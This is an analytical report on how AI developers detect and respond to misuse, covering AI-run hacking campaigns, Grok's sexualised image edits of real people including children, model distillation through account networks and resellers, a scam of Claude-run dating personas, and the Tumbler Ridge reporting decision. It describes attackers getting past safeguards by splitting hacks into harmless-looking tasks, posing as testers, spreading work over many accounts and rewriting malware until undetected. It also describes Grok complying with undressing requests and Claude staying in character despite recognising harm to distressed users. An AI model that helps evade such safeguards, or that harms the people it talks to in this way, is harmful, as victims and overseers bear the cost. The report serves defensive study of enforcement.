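The two-week estimate could be too low, because it starts from the first attack investigators could confirm. The attackers may have spent longer preparing, or made earlier attempts that left no clear evidence.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that the group had hidden where its connections came from, posed as security testers and broken the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. It also spread those tasks over many accounts. Using many accounts probably lengthened the investigation too, since banning one left the others running until staff could connect them.

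The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse an enormous amount of data. A developer can add this kind of analytical capacity within hours, whereas a new specialist may take six months to become fully productive.

Anthropic shared its technical indicators with other AI companies that have threat-sharing agreements with it. A developer that began negotiating such an agreement during an attack would probably finish too late. Anthropic also improved its hacking classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks, but it did not say when either went into use.

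### The Russian-linked and ShinyHunters-linked operations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The findings match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

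The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was. An AI developer that shares a description of such malware may therefore help defenders only until the next version. Closing the group's accounts helps more because it removes the tool that rewrites the malware, at least until the group gets access to another account or model.

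The other operation involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes ShinyHunters as one of the most prolific cybercrime groups of recent months. The suspected affiliates carried out the three-hour takeover. One of them also broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

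Anthropic banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters affiliates and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. For the Russian-linked group, it said only what it said about every hacking case, that it had disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the company said it had banned the accounts in every case.

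Anthropic did not say when it detected either operation. Microsoft described the Russian-linked group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, so the group was active by then, but this does not show whether Anthropic already knew about it. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic explained how a tip from outside researchers led it to find a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic. It could probably give similar information about some hacking cases without helping attackers.

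### What is missing from the timelines

| Step | Extortion | Espionage | Russian-linked | ShinyHunters-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First misuse | Unknown | Up to two weeks before detection | Unknown | Unknown |
| Detection | June 2025, by Anthropic's later account | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Investigation | Unknown | Ten days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bans | On discovery, no date | During the ten days | Yes, no date | Yes, no date |
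| Warnings to victims | Not mentioned | Yes, during the ten days | Not mentioned | Yes, no date |
| Contact with authorities | Yes, no date | Yes, during the ten days | "Where appropriate" | Yes, no date |
| New detection | New classifier and another method, no launch dates | Better classifiers, no launch date | No details | New measures, no details |
| Public disclosure | 27 August 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

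About two months passed between discovery and disclosure in each of the 2025 cases, assuming the extortion campaign was discovered in June. The delay for the 2026 operations could be anywhere from under two weeks to nine months, because Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

A slow public report does little harm if the company has already warned the people at risk. The date of the first warning to a victim would therefore be more useful than the publication date, but Anthropic has not given an exact date for the first warning in any of the four operations.

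### Three-hour attacks and ten-day investigations

The espionage group achieved far less than the 112 consecutive three-hour takeovers that would fit in two weeks. Most of its attempts failed, Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check Claude's claims before going further. Attackers also need a way into each network before they can take it over quickly.

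Banning an account stops Claude from helping with the next attack, but only the victim can remove an intruder who has already broken in. Anthropic found evidence that the espionage group had passed its access to other teams. The Russian-linked group added its own devices to victims' systems and scheduled software to renew its stolen tokens automatically.

Warning victims is itself a lot of work. Suppose it takes two hours to find the right person at an organisation, explain the evidence and answer questions. Warning the espionage group's 30 targets would take 60 hours, and warning the software provider's 200 customers would take 400, or a week's work for ten people. Much of this work doesn't require hacking expertise, so a developer could train general staff for it in advance. Alternatively, the developer could warn only the software provider and rely on it to tell its customers.

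Earlier detection would help more than faster investigation. In the espionage case, up to 24 days passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the ten-day investigation. Twice as many investigators might have cut the investigation to five days and the total to 19. If software had detected the campaign on its second day, the total would have been 12 days even with the original team.

Magaziner suggested an instant flag whenever someone asks a model to look for weaknesses in a system. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said at the same hearing that defenders far outnumber attackers. Most of those flags would therefore be false.

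A developer could use a narrower trigger, such as an account entering several unrelated organisations' networks at once, and have software pause the account until an analyst has reviewed it. Some legitimate testers would lose a few hours of work. That seems reasonable when a real attacker could take over a company in three hours, provided an analyst is available to lift the pause quickly.

### Surge staffing

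Surge staffing means temporarily moving people from their normal work onto an urgent case. Companies already do this when someone breaks into their networks, and AI developers could respond to misuse in much the same way.

Suppose a classifier flags a possible break-in at two in the morning. The analyst on duty uses written severity levels to decide whether the case can wait. At the lowest level, it might join the normal queue, while at the highest, with an attack in progress, the analyst would wake the incident lead. The lead assigns tasks and can approve bans and warnings without calling a meeting. Engineers from other teams search for connected accounts and adjust the classifiers. If nobody on staff understands the system under attack, the lead calls a specialist the company put under contract months earlier. Afterwards, everyone involved reviews what the safeguards missed and uses the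 findings to add permanent detection.

AI developers have disclosed only some of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What developers have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Severity levels | Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts for risk in a study, but has not said whether it ranks live cases this way |
| On-call rota | Anthropic warns applicants for its cyber analyst job about urgent work at weekends and on holidays, but has not described a rota |
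| Incident lead | Unknown |
| Borrowed engineers | Anthropic changed its detection systems after both 2025 campaigns, but did not say who did the work |
| Retained outside experts | Anthropic uses outside specialists to test its policies, but has not said whether any are available in an emergency |
| Review that improves detection | Anthropic and OpenAI both use investigators' findings to improve or test their safeguards |

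The gaps in this table do not show that developers lack these arrangements, because companies have little reason to publish their internal rotas. Google comes close to describing one in written testimony, where Hansen advised organisations that detecting AI misuse typically requires trust and safety, threat intelligence and counter-abuse teams to work together. But this was general advice, and he did not explain how Google moves staff between those teams in an emergency.

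Anthropic's review of banned accounts is the best documented step. In addition to the changes it made after the 2025 campaigns, the company used the review to update its classifiers for identifying the highest-risk users.

Having analysts on duty at night could matter a great deal. Anthropic noticed that the espionage group worked Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. A working day from nine to six in Beijing runs from six in the evening to three in the morning in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. If the only qualified analysts work Californian office hours, a group like this could finish a full day's hacking before anyone reads the first flag.

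Keeping three investigators on duty around the clock for ten days requires 90 eight-hour shifts. Someone who works five days a week can cover about seven of them, so the company needs 13 people, compared with five if it covered only office hours.

Those people have to be taken off other work. In the earlier staffing example, 17 specialists could review 612 flags a day when 590 arrived. If five of them joined an investigation for ten days, the other 12 could review only 432 a day, and about 1,580 flags would pile up. The full team can review only 22 more flags a day than arrive, so it would need more than ten weeks to catch up. A developer whose team is barely large enough for normal work can respond to one emergency, but if a second came a month later, the team would still be working through the backlog from the first.

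Surge staffing takes a long time to prepare. A developer can move trained people in an hour if it has already hired them, agreed who is in charge and given them access to the data.

### Do these campaigns show that enforcement works?

Anthropic sees the espionage case partly as a success. Graham argued that because the attackers had to use an American company's model, Anthropic could detect them, stop them and tell the US government. If they had run an equally capable model on their own computers, no developer would have seen them. Anthropic also warned the targets and improved its classifiers.

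The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that detecting such a complex campaign within two weeks was fast, but pointed out that the attackers could use the AI against their targets throughout that time. Its commentary overstated the attackers' speed by repeating a figure of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had corrected that figure the day after its announcement to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The criticism still holds at the lower speed, because the group broke into several organisations.

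Most of the 30 attempts failed, but that isn't good evidence that enforcement worked, because Anthropic did not say how many its safeguards stopped. Some probably failed because the targets had good security or Claude made mistakes.

The 2026 operations are a harder test, because Anthropic had improved its detection twice by then. Anthropic reported that the methods of the 2025 espionage group had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. One ShinyHunters affiliate kept attacking other organisations for about three weeks with an access key stolen from an Anthropic customer. The new classifiers evidently did not stop people from using Claude for attacks like these. They may have helped Anthropic catch the attackers sooner, but outsiders cannot tell without detection dates.

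Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos-class models, which have stricter safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and investigators can only find misuse they recognise.

These are also all campaigns that Anthropic caught. Martin noted that security experts had largely praised the September report, but that it gave no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. Even those figures would leave out campaigns that nobody noticed. The published cases show that Anthropic can shut down a sophisticated operation once it finds one, but they are much weaker evidence that it finds most of them. In at least three of the four operations, the attackers had stolen data from several organisations before the bans took effect.

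## Grok's image editing in January 2026: a capability released before enforcement was ready

The people who misused Grok in January 2026 mostly made their requests in public, whereas the hackers in Anthropic's cases disguised their work and spread it across many accounts. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. In December 2025, xAI let anyone with an X account use Grok to edit photographs, and users soon used it to turn pictures of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

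After requests surged on 31 December, the company took eight days to limit who could use the feature and 14 to block the edits on X. In the first nine days, Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images.

### Months of warnings, then a surge

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, quote a person who worked on Grok's image generator and, from spring 2025 onwards, often saw requests to undress someone. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views that June. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities.

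X expanded the feature anyway on 29 December, offering users a tool for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days after.

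### How researchers counted the images

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, extrapolated its results from a random sample. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined images from the week before the surge peaked, according to Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

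| Researchers | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Over 20,000 | 53% of images of people showed minimal clothing; 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |

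The Times figure is lower than CCDH's partly because it covers only women. CCDH also used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of its 3 million images may be harmless. Neither group could measure how many of the people pictured had consented. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, reported that the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for images of themselves.

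The estimate for children rests on 101 images in CCDH's sample. Sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 (more than 1,700 a day) to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

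### What the company did

| Date | Days after 31 December | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 | An xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter safeguards |
| 3 January | 3 | Musk threatened consequences for users who made illegal content, and X said it removed such content, suspended accounts and worked with police |
| 8 January (9 January in some reports) | 8 | X limited Grok's image generation to paying users |
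| 14 January | 14 | X blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users |

Some news stories also quoted an apology generated by Grok for an image of two young girls, which according to its text Grok had made on 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that Grok had written the apology at a user's request. The apology is therefore not evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

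X suspended some accounts in the first days of January, but Gold does not say how many. Analysts had clear grounds for these suspensions because xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. However, xAI did not reliably stop Grok from producing this material.

The limit to paying users considerably reduced the number of images, but victims and politicians criticized it, and some called it "insulting" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that the change simply made the images profitable. The measure was defensible as an emergency step, since it took effect quickly and paying customers are usually easier to identify. It makes little sense as a permanent policy, because a subscription does not give someone permission to undress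 another person in an image.

Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He said that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produced something unexpected, the company fixed the problem immediately. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave a similar account in November, saying it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it acts against accounts and notifies police, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

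The company's account does not fit the simple public requests that Grok had apparently been granting since spring, although some users did look for ways around Grok's limits. The company also left the feature open for eight days, which is a long time given that it was producing about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

### Where the official cases stand

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. X announced its stricter block two days later, so outside pressure probably helped prompt it. Indonesia and Malaysia had both restored access by 1 February.

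The other cases have moved slowly. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the British case covers X but not Grok's separate app. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no findings by then and planned another update before the end of the year, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

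Regulators also had trouble finding out what had happened. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator did not know what Grok had done until it investigated, even though it has added 450 people to work on online safety (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for digitally undressing people took effect the week her article was published.

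Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and alleges that X's January statements about its new safeguards were misleading, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

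### How many safety staff there were

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, the most widely repeated figure for its size. Similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. xAI's team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its members were not image moderators. Vergnolle contrasts the figure with Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but this comparison leaves out X's own safety staff and the hundreds of people xAI employed to label Grok's outputs.

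Several departures are better documented. In the weeks before the surge, three xAI employees publicly announced they were leaving: the head of product safety, the leader of a team that trained the model to be safe, and the leader of work on its personality and behaviour. The Information reported in November 2025 that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, though Gold does not say how large the team was.

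According to these reports, X's safety team had little or no control over what Grok posted, and its members found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. A larger team would have had the same difficulty. It is reasonable to infer that X also had too few people reviewing images in January, but the reports cover staffing in less detail and none gives the number of reviewers.

### Could reviewers have kept up?

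Grok posted about 489,000 images a day during the surge. Some Facebook moderators handled 1,000 items a day, and at that rate checking every image would take about 489 people on shift. Twitter had about 1,500 reviewers in 2020, before it became X, so a large social network could have enough reviewers to check every image.

The company could not have assembled the team in time, though. Reviewing the 35,000 images a day that Grok posted before the surge would have taken only 35 people, so a company that planned for that volume would have been short by more than 450 reviewers within days. Even contractors given only two weeks of training would have started after X blocked the edits.

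Human review would also have come too late to protect victims unless reviewers approved each image before Grok posted it. Users would then have had to wait for their images, and during the surge a team of 35 could have approved only about 7% of each day's images. Prior approval would have worked, but mainly by restricting the feature.

Consent is even harder to judge, because a reviewer looking at a picture of a woman in a bikini usually cannot tell whether she asked for it or the user took her photo from someone else's post. At 29 seconds an image, the reviewer has no time to find out. A rule against editing any real person into revealing clothing removes the need to judge consent, but it also blocks people who want such pictures of themselves.

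Sexualized images of children don't raise that difficulty, because nobody's consent makes them acceptable. A small team with good software could have done a great deal about them. CCDH's estimate is equivalent to about 2,100 such images a day. If a classifier caught all of them and half of its flags were correct, reviewers would have had 4,200 images to check each day, which is about a day's work for four people at the pace of Facebook's reviewers. Preparing reports to the authorities would have taken longer. If each report took 20 minutes, 2,100 reports a day would have occupied 88 people working eight-hour days.

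One of the people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues said X lacked suitable software for detecting newly created abuse images. Its filters typically found abuse material by matching it against known illegal images, and a newly edited photo has no match. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Gold that developers can build safeguards that scan an image for a child and make the model more cautious if they find one. These safeguards slow the service down, require more computing and sometimes block harmless requests, but those drawbacks are minor compared with the harm of thousands of sexualised images of children.

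### Limiting the feature instead

Only a restriction, then, could have worked quickly enough to prevent most of these images. X could have limited the feature to paying users on 3 January, when Musk was threatening users with consequences, and Grok might then have posted about a million fewer sexualised images of women. The actual reduction would have been somewhat smaller, because this estimate is based on a steady 200,000 images a day and a limit that stopped nearly all of them.

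A restriction has to cover every way of reaching the model. X's January measures applied to Grok's public account, but users could still make sexual images privately in the Grok app and on its website. X said xAI would also stop the app from creating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still create them. In tests that Reuters published in early February, nine of its reporters gave Grok photos of themselves or colleagues fully clothed. Grok still produced sexualised versions after they warned it that the person had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*).

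The fall in public images may therefore overstate the improvement. The Times and CCDH could count the images Grok posted on X, but they couldn't track what people made in private in the same way. Private images may spread less widely, but victims are also less likely to find out about them and complain. Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts of their own, which is one way to check what the tools still produce. A developer could run similar tests on every product that uses the model before announcing a block.

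Commercial pressure makes restrictions harder to impose. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its position in the app stores. This does not prove that xAI delayed restrictions for the sake of growth, but a company that waits until a feature is popular will find it harder to withdraw.

A gradual release avoids much of this conflict. xAI could have offered photo editing to 1% of X's users, measured how often they tried to misuse it, and expanded access only as fast as its filters and reviewers could handle. It would have seen the same kinds of requests with far fewer images produced, and it could have fixed the problem without taking a popular tool away from millions of people.

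After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse and a manager to handle requests from police. If those hires took the six months estimated earlier for specialists, they would have become fully productive in the summer, long after the surge. A developer that limits a feature in an emergency can use the time to recruit staff and build better filters, provided it keeps the limit in place until the filters work.

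## Users who return after a ban: second accounts, stolen keys and resellers

X could switch off Grok's photo edits for everyone, but removing one person is harder because a developer can only close an account, and the person behind it may open another. Ban evasion means using another account to return to a service after a ban, or to enter it despite being barred. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI had banned, and the operators of the covert platform for virus researchers were back on Claude within days. Some companies evade bans with thousands of accounts at a time.

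### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a smaller AI model on the answers of a larger one. Developers routinely do it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it secretly and on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese AI labs that want Claude's answers need accounts that hide the labs' identities.

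Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, since these labs are its competitors, but distillation also weakens misuse enforcement. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and Anthropic cannot ban anyone from using it. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

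In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Its September threat report describes campaigns by seven labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Internazionale reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Anthropic knew about Alibaba's campaign by June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter to US senators in which Anthropic described 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates these exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 640,000 a day. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a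 day. Either the campaign's daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic found it, or investigators had missed much of the earlier traffic.

The labs spread their requests very differently:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
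| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit on heavy use might catch Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's accounts made fewer requests than many office workers do. The content also looked ordinary because the requests were questions from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded the questions to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

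### Resellers and stolen keys

Labs often buy access from a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to an AI model through accounts that hide the customers' identities. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Relays can charge so little partly because some sell their customers' conversations to AI labs. SenseTime bought such conversations, and MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. A student who buys cheap access for homework may therefore help pay for a distillation campaign, and the homework requests make the relay's traffic look less suspicious.

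Relays also make bans less effective. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts, some of which were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies which customer to bill. If a thief uses the key, banning the account punishes the victim. The developer has to cancel the key and warn its owner, who may be the only one who can tell which requests were genuine.

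Users who return after a ban add to the enforcement workload. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day, so software must make most of these decisions. If a relay with 20,000 accounts had to replace all of them every week, it would add 520,000 bans in six months without gaining any customers.

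Investigating a network of accounts as a whole takes much less work than reviewing each account separately. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 relay accounts would need 833 hours. If an investigator spent 100 hours finding what the accounts had in common, software could close them together and check the next batch for the same pattern.

### The dating apps

An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Customers had a message allowance and could buy coins to refill it. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real workers, who handled the video calls that Claude could not.

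Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Anthropic found that the deception and the charges "were not visible from inside any exchange". Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app, where inventing a character is normal, and the fraud depended on what the studio had told its customers before the conversation began.

In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where customers described serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A classifier run on this reasoning might have flagged some conversations. An analyst who opened one would still have seen what looked like a companion app, and would have needed to know how the studio advertised it.

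The studio's developers also used Claude to build the apps, so investigators could learn much more by looking at the whole organisation. Anthropic banned the employees' own accounts along with those that ran the personas. Other companies' models had produced profile pictures and suggested replies for the human workers, so those companies probably had even less chance of recognising the scheme on their own. Anthropic sent them its findings.

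### How developers link accounts

Instead of banning relay accounts one at a time, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind them and act against all of its accounts. To do this, investigators look for things the accounts share, each of which can have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | What investigators may see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for many accounts | A company pays for its staff |
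| Network | Many accounts connect from one address | They belong to students at one university |
| Device | One computer logs in to many accounts | It is in a public library |
| Behaviour | Many accounts send nearly identical requests | The users have the same assignment or software |

In the February cases, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to identify specific researchers. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

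A request may reveal little until investigators see many like it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might write that once, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Combining signals reduces errors, provided the signals are independent. Suppose 2,000 of a service's million accounts belong to a relay. A network signal that matches 90% of the relay's accounts and 1% of the others would flag 1,800 relay accounts and 9,980 innocent ones, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would belong to the relay. Suppose the service also requires a match on a payment signal, which matches 80% of the flagged relay accounts. If it matches only 0.5% of the flagged innocent accounts, about 50 of them remain and the relay's share rises to 97%. But colleagues often share both an office network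 and a company card. If a fifth of the flagged innocent accounts matched on payment too, 1,996 would remain, and most of the users banned would be innocent.

A mistaken ban on an organisation can affect everyone who works there. In an April 2026 post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a business customer complained that Anthropic had banned its whole organisation. Its administrators could not see their usage or bills because the ban covered their email addresses, and they wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused it. The post gives only one side's account and does not establish whether the ban was a mistake or was related to linked accounts. Individual subscribers can recover their work more easily because Anthropic lets those banned under its usage policy log in to export their data.

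A developer could limit the damage by treating a link as a reason to investigate. It could ban the accounts that broke the rules and ask the owners of accounts that are only linked to them to verify their identity. Anthropic does not say how many of the bans it overturns resulted from a wrong link, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem is.

### Making stolen answers less useful

Developers can also make evasion less rewarding. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for distillation when it launched Fable 5, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied conversations less useful for training other models. These measures apply to every new account, even if no analyst has found it.

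Safeguards may also push attackers to other models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. However, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the White House official Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing Kimi K3.

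### Checking who users are

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It can require this check when it sees signs of reselling or a connection from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Anthropic says the check usually takes less than five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

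Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Persona also collects facial measurements, which count as biometric data, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A leak would be serious because people cannot replace their faces as they can a stolen card. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, so some honest users will be unable to verify their identity. Others have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees asking how to report wrongdoing at work.

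Uren doubts that such checks will do much to stop relays, because the market already includes suppliers who specialise in defeating them. He is probably right about well-funded labs. But a check can help by making each new account more expensive, even if some fake users pass. If a replacement account cost $2 without a check and $30 with one, replacing 5,000 would cost $150,000 instead of $10,000. Relays that sell access at a steep discount would find that harder to afford.

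Identity checks should work better against a lone user who has no supplier, but only if the developer compares new users with those it has banned. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, and it is unclear whether that includes checking them against banned users.

For organisations, Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, plus photo ID from the person applying. This makes it harder to invent thousands of businesses, but a registered shell company like MiniMax's could still pass unless Anthropic also checked who owned it. Ownership checks take longer and would be hardest on new companies and informal research groups with little paperwork. Legitimate businesses that build products on Claude also send many people's requests through one account, so Anthropic has to find out what a business does as well as whether it exists.

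### Sharing warnings between developers

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint warning about distillation. They concluded that these companies spread their activity across several AI providers so that no single provider would detect it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Just Security quotes testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They feared breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, or any startups.

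A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect companies, including smaller developers, that work together in good faith on certain AI security risks, including distillation by Chinese labs and help with biological or cyber weapons. The Just Security article on the bill is by people who support it and helped shape it, so it is not a neutral source, but Meserole's testimony supports its claim that the law is holding companies back from working together. Legal change can be slow. US agencies issued guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in April 2014, and Congress took another 20 months to pass a law protecting that sharing.

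Sharing also makes a wrong ban more harmful. If one developer mistakes a university laboratory for a relay and others copy its decision, the scientists could lose several AI services at once and have to appeal to each company separately. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing technical details instead of conversations, and by checking their own records before acting on another company's warning.

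## Reporting dangerous users to police and biosecurity authorities: the Tumbler Ridge case

A mistaken warning from one AI company to another may lead to an innocent user losing an account, while the same warning to the police may bring armed officers to that user's home. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report a user in British Columbia to the police after she wrote to ChatGPT about gun violence. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

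More reviewers would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. Its software flagged the account, reviewers read it, and about a dozen employees discussed it. The company did not call the police because of its rule for when to do so. A developer can rewrite such a rule in days, but it may need months to arrange who will receive its reports, and only legislators can make reporting compulsory.

### From the flag to the shooting

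Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. Some of the employees who discussed her account saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The managers decided not to contact police, and OpenAI banned the account.

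On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. The public heard about the earlier ban from news reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

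She had also opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI already had software for catching banned users who came back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. The ban therefore left OpenAI knowing less about someone several of its staff considered dangerous, and nobody outside the company knew there was a reason to watch her.

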